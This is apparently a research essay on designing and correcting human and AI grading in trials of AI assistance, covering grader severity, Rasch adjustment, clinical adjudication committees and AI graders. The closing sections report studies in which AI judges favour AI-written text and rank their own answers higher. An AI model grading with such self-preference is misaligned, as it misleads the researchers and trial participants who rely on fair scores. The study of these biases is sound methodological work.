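*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses real data from a safety benchmark in which three AI judges assessed 141 responses. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

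Messing then projected the precision of other designs. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Messing recommends starting with a small pilot in which every judge scores every item. This can show which sources of error matter most, but it can't measure them all precisely. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in severity between the three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A pilot with three human graders would have the same problem, so researchers should check that their design still works if graders differ more than the pilot suggests.

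### Choosing and training graders

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) notes that large testing companies employ big pools of trained career raters, and that some research finds few large rater effects in those pools. AI developers more often hire crowd workers, or experts for short projects. These groups may be smaller and less well trained, so one unusual rater can affect the result more. Graders in most trials of AI assistance are probably more like these groups.

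Experts are expensive, so a trial may have to choose between a few experts and a larger group of competent graders. Suppose two experts share the 160 plans in the invented trial and have a remaining error variance of 1.00 instead of 1.75. The standard error is 0.40, compared with 0.35 for eight ordinary graders, because the preferences of eight graders average out better.

That comparison assumes the ordinary graders can recognise the faults that matter. In Chi's study, members of the public missed the same faults as one another, so hiring more of them wouldn't have exposed those faults. Researchers can test applicants on practice plans that contain known serious faults, then hire as many as they can afford from those who find the faults.

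Graders also train on practice plans from outside the trial. Each grader marks a set alone, the group compares scores, and the researchers clarify the rubric wherever graders interpreted it differently. The graders then mark a new set, because agreement on plans they have already discussed is weak evidence that they will agree on others. The practice plans should include both AI-assisted and unassisted work, so that graders learn to apply the rubric to both kinds before they grade the trial's plans.

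If training halved the remaining error in the invented trial, it would improve precision as much as adding a second grader for every plan. But training has limits, and Globerson's two specialists were still far from perfect agreement after several rounds.

Researchers should finalize the rubric before the trial starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends piloting the scoring on sample outputs and prohibiting changes during the study. If a change is unavoidable, researchers should report results under both the old and new rubrics.

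### Drift

A grader's severity can change during a long marking period, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes in a discussion of work-sample tests. Suppose that graders become half a point stricter halfway through, and that the first half of the pile contains 75% of the AI arm's plans but only 25% of the control arm's. The AI arm then gains

$$0.5 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.25 \text{ points}$$

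for no good reason. Shuffling removes this bias on average, so it matters more than any later check.

To monitor drift, researchers can put a few practice plans with agreed scores into every batch, or compare hidden repeats from early and late in the marking. Either method needs a fair number of plans. With the inconsistency variance of 0.75 assumed above, ten repeats would measure one grader's drift with a margin of error of about ±0.76 points. Pooling the repeats from four graders would halve the margin but miss drift if some graders became stricter and others more lenient.

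If a grader has clearly drifted, the researchers can retrain that person and have the whole batch marked again. Re-marking only the work whose scores look wrong would let the researchers' expectations influence the result. They should write the rule for re-marking before the trial and apply it without knowing which arm each piece of work came from.

### Adjusting for severity with the many-facet Rasch model

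Researchers can also estimate each grader's severity and adjust the scores for it. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre published in 1989, does this by placing deliverables, rubric items and graders on one scale. For a plan's score on one item,

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k$$

where $P_k$ is the probability that the grader gives a score of *k*, θ is the quality of the plan, δ is the difficulty of the item, λ is the grader's severity and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of moving up from a score of *k* − 1 to *k*.

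Suppose grading is pass or fail, τ is zero, and a plan's quality is one unit above the item's difficulty. A grader of average severity (λ = 0) would pass the plan 73% of the time, and a grader one unit harsher would pass it 50% of the time. Fitting the model to many such scores gives estimates of each plan's quality and each grader's severity.

Kishore reports that language testing researchers have long used generalizability theory to design the grading and Rasch models to identify problems with individual raters. In a trial where every grader marks equally many plans from each arm, differences in severity cancel out, so adjusting for them should barely change the average difference between arms. The adjustment is more useful if a grader leaves halfway through and the plans they marked are unevenly split between arms, or if participants receive their individual scores.

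Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a version of the model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Their version also estimates whether a rater avoids the ends of the scale. One rater, R10, was harsh and reluctant to use extreme scores. In the raw averages, T5 was the best of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

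The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They couldn't estimate a single model that covered all the sources of summaries, so they fitted a separate model for each source. As a result, it is unclear whether the adjusted scores are on exactly the same scale.

Estimating severity also requires graders to mark some of the same plans. If one grader marks only the AI arm and another marks only the control arm, a Rasch model can't distinguish a lenient grader from a better set of plans. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest collecting three to five ratings for each output and ensuring that no group of raters works on an isolated set. In a trial, randomly assigning plans to graders partly addresses this problem, since each grader's plans should be of similar quality on average, but shared plans make the severity estimates more precise.

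Researchers can also have the model estimate each grader's severity separately in each arm, which would identify anyone unusually hard on AI-assisted work. But the model measures severity relative to the other graders, so it can't detect a preference they all share, and neither can the measures of agreement.

Two recent papers used Rasch models to compare AI raters with people. *Rating the Raters* (2026) built a scale from human ratings of hate speech and then placed AI raters on it. All the AI raters were less severe than the median person, which on this scale means they flagged content more readily. *Judging the Judges* used an English language arts assessment and found that the AI's overall severity was similar to a human expert's. An AI grader's severity on one task may therefore be a poor guide to its severity on another.

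## Adjudication committees and how they settle disagreement

Even trained graders will sometimes give the same plan a 4 and an 8, or disagree about whether to accept a code change. Clinical trials have an established procedure for such cases. An *adjudication committee* is a group of experts, normally blinded, who decide outcomes under written rules. They mostly answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had a stroke. In a trial of AI assistance, the equivalent question is whether a plan would work or a code change is fit to use. (The blinded three-member committee in the Active Site trial had a different job, because it decided who had followed the protocol, not who had succeeded.)

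### From the charter to the recorded vote

The current guidance for drug trials is E6(R3), the guideline on good clinical practice from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for regulators and drug companies. It lets a trial's organisers decide whether to have an adjudication committee. Members should have relevant expertise and no unmanaged conflicts of interest, follow written procedures and document their decisions. They should usually not know who received which treatment, even if everyone else in the trial does. Researchers could apply all of this guidance to graded work almost unchanged.

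A committee's written procedures are called its *charter*. For a trial of plans, the charter has to define a workable plan, list what goes into each file, and set the rules for disagreements and ties. It should also specify who replaces a member who learns which arm a participant was in. Researchers need to finish the charter before grading starts, because members arguing about a plan may favour whichever rule supports their side.

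Next, staff prepare a file for each case. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes this step in POINT, a trial that gave 4,881 people aspirin plus either clopidogrel or a placebo after a minor stroke or a brief warning stroke. When hospital staff suspected a new stroke, heart attack or bleed, they uploaded a checklist, a short summary, and redacted copies of the medical notes, scan reports and laboratory results.

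Redaction doesn't always hide the treatment. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, the study protocol for a Danish trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks, acknowledges that the blinded committee could work out from the medical record which arm a patient was in, in most cases. Writing style can likewise reveal the arm to committees that judge plans. They should therefore get the normalized copy, the task and the rubric, but not the first graders' comments, since a remark such as "reads like ChatGPT" would pass one grader's suspicion on to the whole committee.

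Two members then read the file independently. In POINT, software picked them at random from the relevant specialists. *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* (2024) describes a different arrangement for REVISE, a trial of a stomach-acid drug. After the whole committee had practised on 20 cases, one member would read every case and a randomly assigned colleague would do the second reading. Having the same person read every case keeps the standard consistent, but that person's preferences then affect every decision.

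Members of POINT's adjudication committee knew the hospital's diagnosis and either confirmed or rejected it. Knowing the diagnosis could have biased them towards agreeing with it, so a committee member who reads a plan shouldn't see its earlier scores.

If the two readers disagree, the charter determines what happens next:

| Trial | After two readers disagree |
|---|---|
| POINT | A third member reads the case independently. If all three differ, the chair decides |
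| REVISE | The two readers talk by video. If they still disagree, a third reads the case without knowing their answers |
| ATTACK, a trial of aspirin in kidney disease | The two readers discuss the case. If they can't agree, they discuss it with the chair |

The ATTACK rule comes from the trial's protocol, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*. A more recent protocol, *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications* (2026), also has a manual for referring uncertain cases and keeps the committee's decisions independent of the team running the trial.

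Some committees save work by giving easy cases fewer readings. In *The effect of SENATOR*, a trial of software that advises on older patients' treatment, up to five members could review a suspected drug reaction. But one blinded reviewer was enough if the local doctor was confident that it was or was not a reaction, and both a liaison officer and the reviewer agreed. The local doctor knew which arm the patient was in, so an unblinded opinion could reduce the amount of checking. In a trial of graded work, a blinded grader can make that first judgment instead.

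The committee records every member's vote and reasons, before and after any discussion. Researchers can then see whether split votes were more common in one arm. POINT's committee recorded its votes online, but it never received the same case twice, so Farrant and colleagues could not check how consistent each member was.

Held (2018), in *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?*, reports that large centres most often use two independent reviewers, but that no scientific evidence shows how best to organise the review.

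### When two scores count as a disagreement

A disagreement is obvious when one reader passes a plan and the other fails it. With marks out of ten, researchers have to choose how large a gap they will tolerate. If two randomly chosen graders mark each of the 80 plans in the invented trial, the gap between their marks has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the committee's workload depends heavily on the rule:

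| Gap that sends a plan to a third reader | Plans sent, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| More than 1 point | 49 |
| More than 2 points | 25 |
| More than 3 points | 11 |
| More than 4 points | 4 |

Researchers can also send a fixed share of answers to adjudication, instead of every answer whose scores differ by a set amount. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), two experts scored 360 AI answers to medical cases on a 24-point scale. Their scores differed on 125 answers, mostly by one or two points. The researchers sent a third rater only the 5% of answers with the largest gaps, which were 18 answers with gaps of three to eight points.

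That was reasonable for two experts who agreed so closely (ICC 0.97). In the invented trial, a 5% rule would leave gaps of nearly four points unexamined. If the trial has a pass mark, the rule should also cover any plan with one mark on each side of it. With a pass mark of 6.5, marks of 6 and 7 lead to opposite verdicts even though they are closer together than 8 and 10, which both pass.

### Averages and third readers

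Researchers commonly settle disagreements in four ways:

| Method | How it reaches a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Takes the mean of independent marks | One careless mark can move the result |
| Majority vote | Takes the verdict that most graders chose | Errors that most graders share survive |
| Third reader | Adds a reading when the first two disagree | Nobody checks cases where both were wrong |
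| Discussion to consensus | Members explain their reasons until they agree | A persuasive member can be wrong |

For marks out of ten, few methods improve on averaging. In the AI-answer study, the third rater's score replaced the other two, which can make the result less precise than averaging would. If grading errors follow a bell curve, the average of two marks is just as accurate when the marks are far apart as when they are close, because the errors that push them apart also cancel in the average.

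In the invented trial, the average of two marks has an error variance of 1.00, and a single third mark has an error variance of 2.00. The first two marks differ by more than two points on 25 plans. Replacing their average with a third mark on those plans would raise the standard error of the trial's result from 0.40 to 0.42. Averaging all three marks would be slightly more precise than keeping the two-mark average, and the gain would be about the same as from recruiting three more participants.

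If large gaps between marks come from blunders, such as a grader missing an appendix or typing a 3 instead of an 8, the median of three marks works well because one wild mark can't move it far. The best way to settle a disagreement also depends on whether it is about a fact or a judgment. Graders who disagree about whether the library plan tests its backup can reread the page. Rereading may not help if they disagree about whether the plan is good enough, and averaging their marks is then fairer than making one of them give in.

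### Majority votes

Suppose three graders each judge a plan correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.94$$

A majority vote of three graders lowers the error rate from 15% for a single grader to 6%. Two matching votes settle the result, so the third grader needs to read only the plans on which the first two disagree. That is about a quarter of plans, so the 80 plans in the invented trial would need about 180 readings instead of 240.

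The size of the remaining error rate matters because errors hide part of the gain even when they are equally common in both arms. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, use this formula for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} \times (1 - \text{false passes} - \text{false fails})$$

The false-pass rate is the share of bad plans that pass, and the false-fail rate is the share of good plans that fail. Suppose a plan in the invented trial counts as workable if it meets a quality threshold that 40% of the control arm's plans meet. If quality follows a bell curve, the true gain of 0.6 points means that about 56% of the AI arm's plans meet it, a gap of 15.8 percentage points. One grader who is right 85% of the time would find a gap of 11.1 percentage points on average, and a majority vote of three such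 graders would find 13.9.

The improvement from 85% to 94% depends on graders making errors independently, which can be unrealistic when some plans are hard to judge. Suppose that 70% of the plans are so clear that every grader judges them correctly, while the other 30% are so close to the line that each grader is effectively guessing and is right half the time. Each grader is still right 85% of the time overall. But a majority of three guesses is also right only half the time, so the committee is right 85% of the time too.

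A majority can do worse than one grader if some plans are misleading. Suppose graders always judge 75% of the plans correctly but are right only 40% of the time about the rest, perhaps because those plans sound expert and contain a hidden fault. Each grader is then right 85% of the time overall, while a majority of three is right 84% of the time.

Discussion can also make errors less independent. If two members follow a dominant colleague on half of the plans and vote independently on the rest, the committee's majority is right about 89% of the time instead of 94%. If the dominant member is right only 75% of the time and the others always follow, the committee is also right 75% of the time, compared with 91% if all three voted independently.

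Kahan and colleagues simulated trials with 1,000 patients that would have detected the treatment's effect 80% of the time with perfect assessment. When each assessor misclassified 20% of the patients and their errors were weakly correlated (0.10), using three assessors instead of one raised the chance of detecting the effect from 40.1% to 55.9%. When the correlation was 0.90, the chance rose only from 39.6% to 39.7%. They conclude that more than three assessors are rarely worthwhile, because published correlations between assessors are often above 0.5.

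That last step is doubtful because the simulation's correlation is between graders' errors, while published figures measure overall agreement, which also rises when graders are right together. Two graders who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, have a kappa of 0.49 if half of the plans deserve to pass. A kappa near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that extra graders wouldn't help. To find out whether graders share errors, researchers need practice plans whose correct verdict they already know.

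### Discussion and RAND's scoring method

Discussion is most useful when one member has noticed something the others missed. The *Delphi method* is meant to keep this benefit while limiting the pressure to conform. Experts score privately, hear one another's reasons and then score again. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the US research organisation RAND, used this method to score plans written by teams with and without AI.

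Eight experts took part, four in biology and four in security. Before a two-day meeting, each scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility in their own field. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one with the highest. Those in between then added any points that nobody had raised. Afterwards, all the experts submitted final scores, which the main analysis used.

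Having the graders with the lowest and highest scores speak first makes it harder for the group to ignore an unusual opinion, and nobody has to give in because graders submit their own final scores instead of negotiating a single one. But the grader with the lowest score always speaks first, so criticism influences the rest of the discussion.

Mouton and colleagues combined the biological score *B* and the operational score *O* as a geometric mean:

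$$\text{viability} = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

A plan that scored 9 for one part and 1 for the other would get 3, not the ordinary average of 5. This makes sense when a plan needs both parts to work.

The wording of the nine-point scale may have caused some avoidable disagreement, because two experts could have agreed about a plan's flaws and still chosen different numbers. A 6 meant "only minor flaws" and minimal adjustment, while a 7 meant no significant flaws but "moderate adaptation". An 8 meant no major flaws, which is also true of a plan with only minor flaws.

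The process lowered the experts' scores by more than half a point on average. One plan arrived late, so only four experts scored it and it was never discussed at the meeting. Its score isn't comparable with the others and may be about half a point too high. The fall in the other scores may be justified, because once someone points out a real flaw, everyone who missed it has a reason to mark the plan down.

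A fall of half a point in both arms would not change the difference between them. But suppose discussion in the invented trial lowered the AI arm's scores by an average of 0.5 points and the control arm's by 0.2. The estimated average gain would drop from 0.6 to 0.3. Perhaps the members found real faults behind the polished prose, or perhaps one of them said "this is obviously a chatbot" and the others graded more harshly. If the researchers kept only the final scores, nobody could tell that discussion had halved the estimated gain.

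The original scores, given before discussion, are also the only ones that can measure agreement, because graders who must reach consensus agree on every plan by the end, however much they disagreed at first. Three matching scores after a discussion contain less information than three independent ones, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the precision. Researchers should decide in advance which set of scores will give the main result, and publish the estimated gain from both.

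### How much committees change trial results

In many clinical trials, hospital staff assess an outcome first and a central committee assesses it again, so researchers can calculate the treatment's effect from either set of assessments. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) compared the two estimates in 47 trials with 275,078 patients, all with subjective yes-or-no outcomes. It used a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that the hospital staff's assessments showed a larger benefit.

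Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, discuss a similar comparison from their earlier review of 15 stroke trials with 69,560 participants. Neither review found an average difference:

| Trials | Number | Ratio of on-site to committee effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, all trials | 47 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| On-site assessors blinded | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
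| On-site assessors not blinded, committee reviewed the events they reported | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
| On-site assessors not blinded, committee reviewed events found independently | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Stroke trials | 15 | 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09) |

POINT shows how a committee can correct many cases while barely changing the result. Hospital staff counted 299 patients with a major event, and the committee counted 281. The count fell from 129 to 121 in the clopidogrel arm and from 170 to 160 in the placebo arm, or about 6% in each. Because the blinded staff had over-reported events about equally in both arms, the hazard ratio, which compares the rates of events in the two arms, changed only from 0.76 to 0.75.

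Staff who know which treatment a participant received may make more mistakes in one arm than in the other, and a blinded committee can correct some of them. The Cochrane subgroups provide weak evidence of this. In the subgroup where the committee had an independent source of cases, the ratio of 0.76 suggests that unblinded staff exaggerated the benefit, though it comes from only two trials. Cochrane reports a significant difference between the three subgroups (P = 0.03), but Godolphin and colleagues quote the P value as 0.07, and a simple test using the published estimates and intervals gives about 0.16.

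Simulations provide a stronger case for adjudication. Using data from five stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues found that misclassifying roughly 2% to 6% of participants in a way that favoured one arm was enough to change a trial's result. Random misclassification had far less effect, and one simulated trial with 5,000 patients missed a real effect only when about 65% of events were misclassified. Yet none of the actual stroke trials they reviewed would have reached a different conclusion without its committee.

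Adjudication is expensive given that small effect on results. Across nine stroke trials, its cost ranged from about £2,700 to £136,000, and came to roughly £2,300 for each decision it changed. Godolphin and colleagues conclude that blinded trials may not need a committee, but that one matters more when the assessors can't be blinded. They carried out half of the 12 studies in their review, and in the earlier review they could get usable data from only 15 of 89 eligible trials.

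For trials of AI assistance, this mostly favors spending the money on the initial grading. Researchers can usually blind the first graders, which removes the best reason for having a committee. But stroke is a fairly objective outcome, and hospitals and committees agreed on it about 90% of the time in three large trials. In another trial, they agreed only 54% of the time on whether a treatment had caused a serious adverse event. Grading a plan is more like judging the cause of an adverse event, so a committee would probably change more individual verdicts than it does in stroke trials. A sensible compromise is to use two blinded graders for every plan and save the committee for split verdicts, possible blunders and cases that the rubric doesn't cover.

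### The cases a committee never sees

Committees often review only events that others have reported, so they can reject a false report but can't add an event that nobody reported. In ten of the 15 stroke trials, they saw only cases that hospital staff had identified, and in five of those ten the staff knew the treatment. ICH's guideline also describes committees as reviewing endpoints that investigators report.

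For graded work, the same problem arises if a committee checks only the plans that a first grader passed. Take an invented example with 100 plans in each arm, half of them good, so that AI makes no difference. The first grader knows the arms and favours AI. The committee makes no mistakes, but it sees only the plans that passed:

| | AI arm | Control arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans that the first grader passed | 45 | 35 | |
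| Bad plans that the first grader passed | 10 | 5 | |
| Total passes before the committee's review | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| Passes after the committee's review | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Passes if the committee had seen every plan | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The committee removes all 15 bad plans, but the AI arm still appears ten plans ahead because the first grader wrongly rejected 15 good control plans and only five good AI plans. The result now looks more trustworthy, since a blinded committee has confirmed every success.

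Blinding the first grader removes the favouritism but not the missed successes. Kahan and colleagues show that reviewing only the reported events reduces false positives and increases false negatives, because a real event now has to get past two assessors. In the yes-or-no version of the invented trial, where the true gap is 15.8 points, suppose that the first grader is right 85% of the time and the committee is a majority of three such graders, with all their errors independent:

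| Who decides | Average observed gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First grader alone | 11.1 |
| Committee reviews only the plans that passed | 12.5 |
| Committee reviews every plan | 13.9 |

If one second grader as skilled as the first, instead of the committee, reviewed the passes, the average gap would be 11.1 points. This is the same gap the first grader would have found alone, because the rise in false fails would cancel the drop in false passes.

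Kahan and colleagues recommend that the first assessor send the committee everything except clear non-events. For plans, the first grader would reject only hopeless ones and pass all the doubtful ones to the committee. Researchers can also send the committee a random sample of the rejected plans from each arm. If the committee reverses three of 15 sampled rejections in the control arm and none of 15 in the AI arm, the first grader may have missed more good work from people without AI, although samples this small can't show that reliably.

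Code is often screened by automated tests before anyone reviews it. If maintainers review only the changes that pass, they can catch poor code that the tests missed, but they won't see correct code that failed a faulty test of the kind OpenAI found. If such tests favour AI-assisted code, the control arm will lose more good work. Reviewers should therefore also see some of the failed changes, without the test results.

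### AI as the first reader

AI could make it affordable to check every case instead of a selection. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, using 1,046 recorded calls with patients or their relatives from a randomized trial of heart scans in China. They trained a small language model to answer five questions about each call, such as whether the patient had died, been in hospital or had surgery. The trial's own committee had judged the main outcome from medical records, so the model's answers did not affect the trial's result.

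Three follow-up professionals set the researchers' reference answers from the calls, and the model gave the same answer 93.7% of the time. A person could easily spot some of the model's mistakes. It sometimes counted surgery from before the trial as new, and once the speech-recognition software misheard a word as "dead", so the model reported a death despite the rest of the conversation.

For hospital stays, the model matched the reference on only 82.7% of calls and detected about 89% of the stays. If staff sent the committee only the calls in which the model found a stay, the committee would not see about one stay in nine. Also sending the "uncertain" answers and a random sample of the "no" answers would reveal some of the missed stays.

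Shi and colleagues also compared the model's accuracy between the trial's arms and found almost the same overall agreement in both (93.4% and 93.9%). But for the question about medication, a separate analysis found that the model's agreement with the reference was associated with the trial arm (P = 0.004). They tested many factors, so this could be a chance finding. Still, error rates on a single question can differ between arms even when overall agreement is similar, so researchers who use AI to sort cases should compare its errors between the arms for each outcome they plan to report.

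## AI models as graders

The language model in Shi's study answered five narrow questions about each phone call. An AI grader can do a human grader's whole job, reading a plan and giving it a mark, for very little money. However, its marks may be inaccurate. In trials of AI assistance, it may also give one arm's work higher marks for its style, because an AI model helped to write that work.

### Setting up an AI grader

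In the simplest method, researchers write one prompt containing the grading instructions, the rubric, the task and sometimes a reference answer that would earn full marks. Software adds each deliverable to this prompt and sends it to the model, preferably in a fresh session so that one deliverable can't influence the mark for the next. Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.

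AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader of handwritten computer graphics exams. The model received the marking scheme, grading rules and output format in three files, and ten copies of it graded 60 papers in about 45 minutes. On 20 of the papers, the AI's totals correlated at 0.97 with the instructor's but averaged 0.68 marks higher on a 20-mark scale. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of leniency, which would cancel out of a trial's comparison only if it were equal in both arms.

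AlGhamdi also had the AI grade 15 other papers twice, a week apart, and the two sets of marks agreed closely (ICC 0.96). Repeated runs measure consistency but not accuracy, and AlGhamdi cites a study of five models in which the more consistent ones were no more accurate.

An AI model can grade every deliverable in a trial, so its severity cancels out of the comparison between arms. It doesn't tire, and grading a thousand deliverables takes hardly more effort than grading 80. But a single model counts as a single grader, however many times it runs, and any preference in its grading applies to every deliverable.

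### RAND's two studies

RAND first tested an AI grader on biology in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The grader scored 11 AI models' answers to knowledge questions and their instructions for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary checks, it graded about as well as human experts, but Persaud and colleagues said that a firm conclusion would need a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

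The second study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), partly provided one. It compared five ways of setting up an AI grader, using four sets of work that people had already scored. The simplest was a single prompt with the original rubric. The other four used a rubric that an AI model had rewritten in more detail, a grader that judged each listed item separately, a rubric that a model had broken into weighted sub-criteria, and a prompt that software had tuned on artificial examples.

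The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's score and the human reference score, as a share of the scale. "Split rubric" means separate items for the two biology tasks and weighted sub-criteria for the other two.

| Work graded | Single prompt | Rewritten rubric | Split rubric | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School students' essays | 13% | 13% | 14% | 20% |
| AI replies to harmful requests | 10% | 44% | 24% | 47% |
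| AI answers on biology techniques | 12% | 13% | 14% | 12% |
| AI agents' work on a computational biology task | 4% | 13% | 9% | 19% |

The single prompt was best or nearly best throughout. Dev and colleagues suspect that rewriting the rubric added noise and that the tuned prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely. The result suggests that people should write the detailed criteria and let the AI apply them unchanged. It isn't evidence against checkable rubrics, since experts had already written lists of up to 22 items for the biology answers.

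Dev and colleagues also recruited three non-experts for the essays and three for the biology answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1 was about three percentage points closer to the experts than the non-experts were. On biology, it was 5.3 points closer in a simple comparison. In an analysis that allowed for differences between individual graders, it was only 1.5 points closer, which could be chance. The AI used less than a thousandth as much time and money.

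The models were old and mostly from OpenAI, and Dev and colleagues advise others to check their own AI graders against experts before relying on them. For a trial of AI assistance, the choice of material is a bigger limitation. Each of the four sets contained either only students' work or only AI output, so an AI grader with a strong bias toward AI writing could have done well on all of them.

### Agreement with an average

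Dev and colleagues compared the AI's scores with experts' scores, which for the essays and the biology answers were averages from two or three people. They didn't report how much a single expert's scores differed from the other experts' scores, so it is hard to say whether an error of 12% is good.

Comparing the AI with an average also flatters it, because the experts' individual errors partly cancel. Suppose that an AI grader in the invented trial is exactly as accurate as one human grader, with the same error variance of 1.75, and that all errors are independent. If *k* people mark every plan, the correlation between the AI's marks and their average is

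$$r = \frac{2.25}{\sqrt{(2.25 + 1.75)\,(2.25 + 1.75/k)}}$$

Suppose an AI grades as well as one expert. Its scores might correlate 0.56 with one expert's scores, 0.70 with the average of five experts' scores, and 0.75 with an average of so many experts' scores that no error remains. A paper might report that the AI's correlation with the five-person panel was 0.70 while two experts' correlation with each other was only 0.56. Readers would wrongly conclude that the AI was better than an expert.

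A fairer test treats the AI as one more rater and compares each human with the average of the others. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to recorded conversations from an earlier randomized trial about discussing serious illness. The actors who played the patients had rated the clinicians' communication, and four other professionals had rated the recordings without knowing the actors' scores. GPT-5.4 read only the transcripts.

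| Rater | Compared with the average of | Correlation | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party rater 2 | The other four human sources | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Third-party rater 0 | The other four human sources | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | All five human sources | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | The four third-party raters | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Actors | The four third-party raters | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Third-party rater 3 | The other four human sources | 0.64 | 0.64 |
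| Third-party rater 1 | The other four human sources | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The AI ranks third on correlation either way. It had a slight advantage because it was compared with five sources, while each human was compared with only four. In the invented trial, that advantage would be about 0.01.

Two other choices probably matter more. Hasan and colleagues tried ten combinations of model and reasoning setting and picked this one partly for its low error on the same ratings, whereas nobody had picked the human raters that way. They also rescaled each rater's scores to a common range, which removes much of the difference in severity that an ICC for absolute agreement should count. For one of the three skills, being explicit, the AI's correlation with the human average was only 0.43, which the overall figure doesn't show.

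The clinicians in those recordings were speaking for themselves, so this study could not have revealed a preference for AI writing either.

### When the grader prefers AI writing

Several studies have compared how humans and AI models judge the same human-written and AI-written texts. In Liu's study, for example, AI reviewers scored AI-written research proposals about a point higher than human-written ones, while human reviewers saw no difference.

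Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found something similar with 100 human and 100 AI short stories, all unlabelled. Human readers rated the AI stories 0.15 points higher for novelty, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI judge rated them 0.70 points higher. For overall creativity, the AI judge's gap was only 0.10 points, about the same as the human readers'. But it gave every AI story 5 out of 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90, so its scores were too close to the maximum to reveal a preference.

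In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), human and AI judges chose between two products, papers or films after reading a description of each, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4. For products, AI judges chose the one GPT-4 had described 89% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The difference was smaller for papers (78% and 61%) and films (70% and 58%). The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the models tested are now old.

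The preference doesn't appear everywhere. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had an AI model rewrite human documents, and an AI judge didn't rate the new versions as more relevant to a search. Relevance is a narrow question, and rewriting a document hardly changes its subject, so style was less able to affect these ratings than it is to affect judgments of novelty.

In a trial, this preference would be differential error, which repeated runs can't remove. Length could add to the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that an answer twice as long as another to the same question scored 0.59 points higher on a five-point scale, after adjusting for which model wrote each answer. Some of the longer answers were probably better, but a word limit is even more useful with an AI grader than with human graders.

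### Do AI models favour their own work?

An AI grader may be especially generous to text from the same model or the same company's models, a bias called *self-preference*. It is easy to overestimate because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by treating the consensus of several other models as the answer's true quality and subtracting it from the score the model gave itself.

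Ansari and colleagues made a similar comparison with recent models. Eight models from four companies answered 620 clinical questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models ranked their own answers higher, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric made little difference.

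Claude Opus 5's self-preference was below average, at 0.97 places, even though it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition. The other models also ranked its answers best. Without this comparison with outside judges, its high ranking of its own answers would have looked like extreme bias.

The figure of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far a typical model lifts its own answer, because the other judges lift theirs too. Each place a judge's own answer gains pushes the other seven down by an average of a seventh of a place. After correcting for this, a typical model lifts its own answer by about 1.07 places. The study doesn't show which rankings were right, because all the judges were AI models and the physicians' review of the answers was unfinished.

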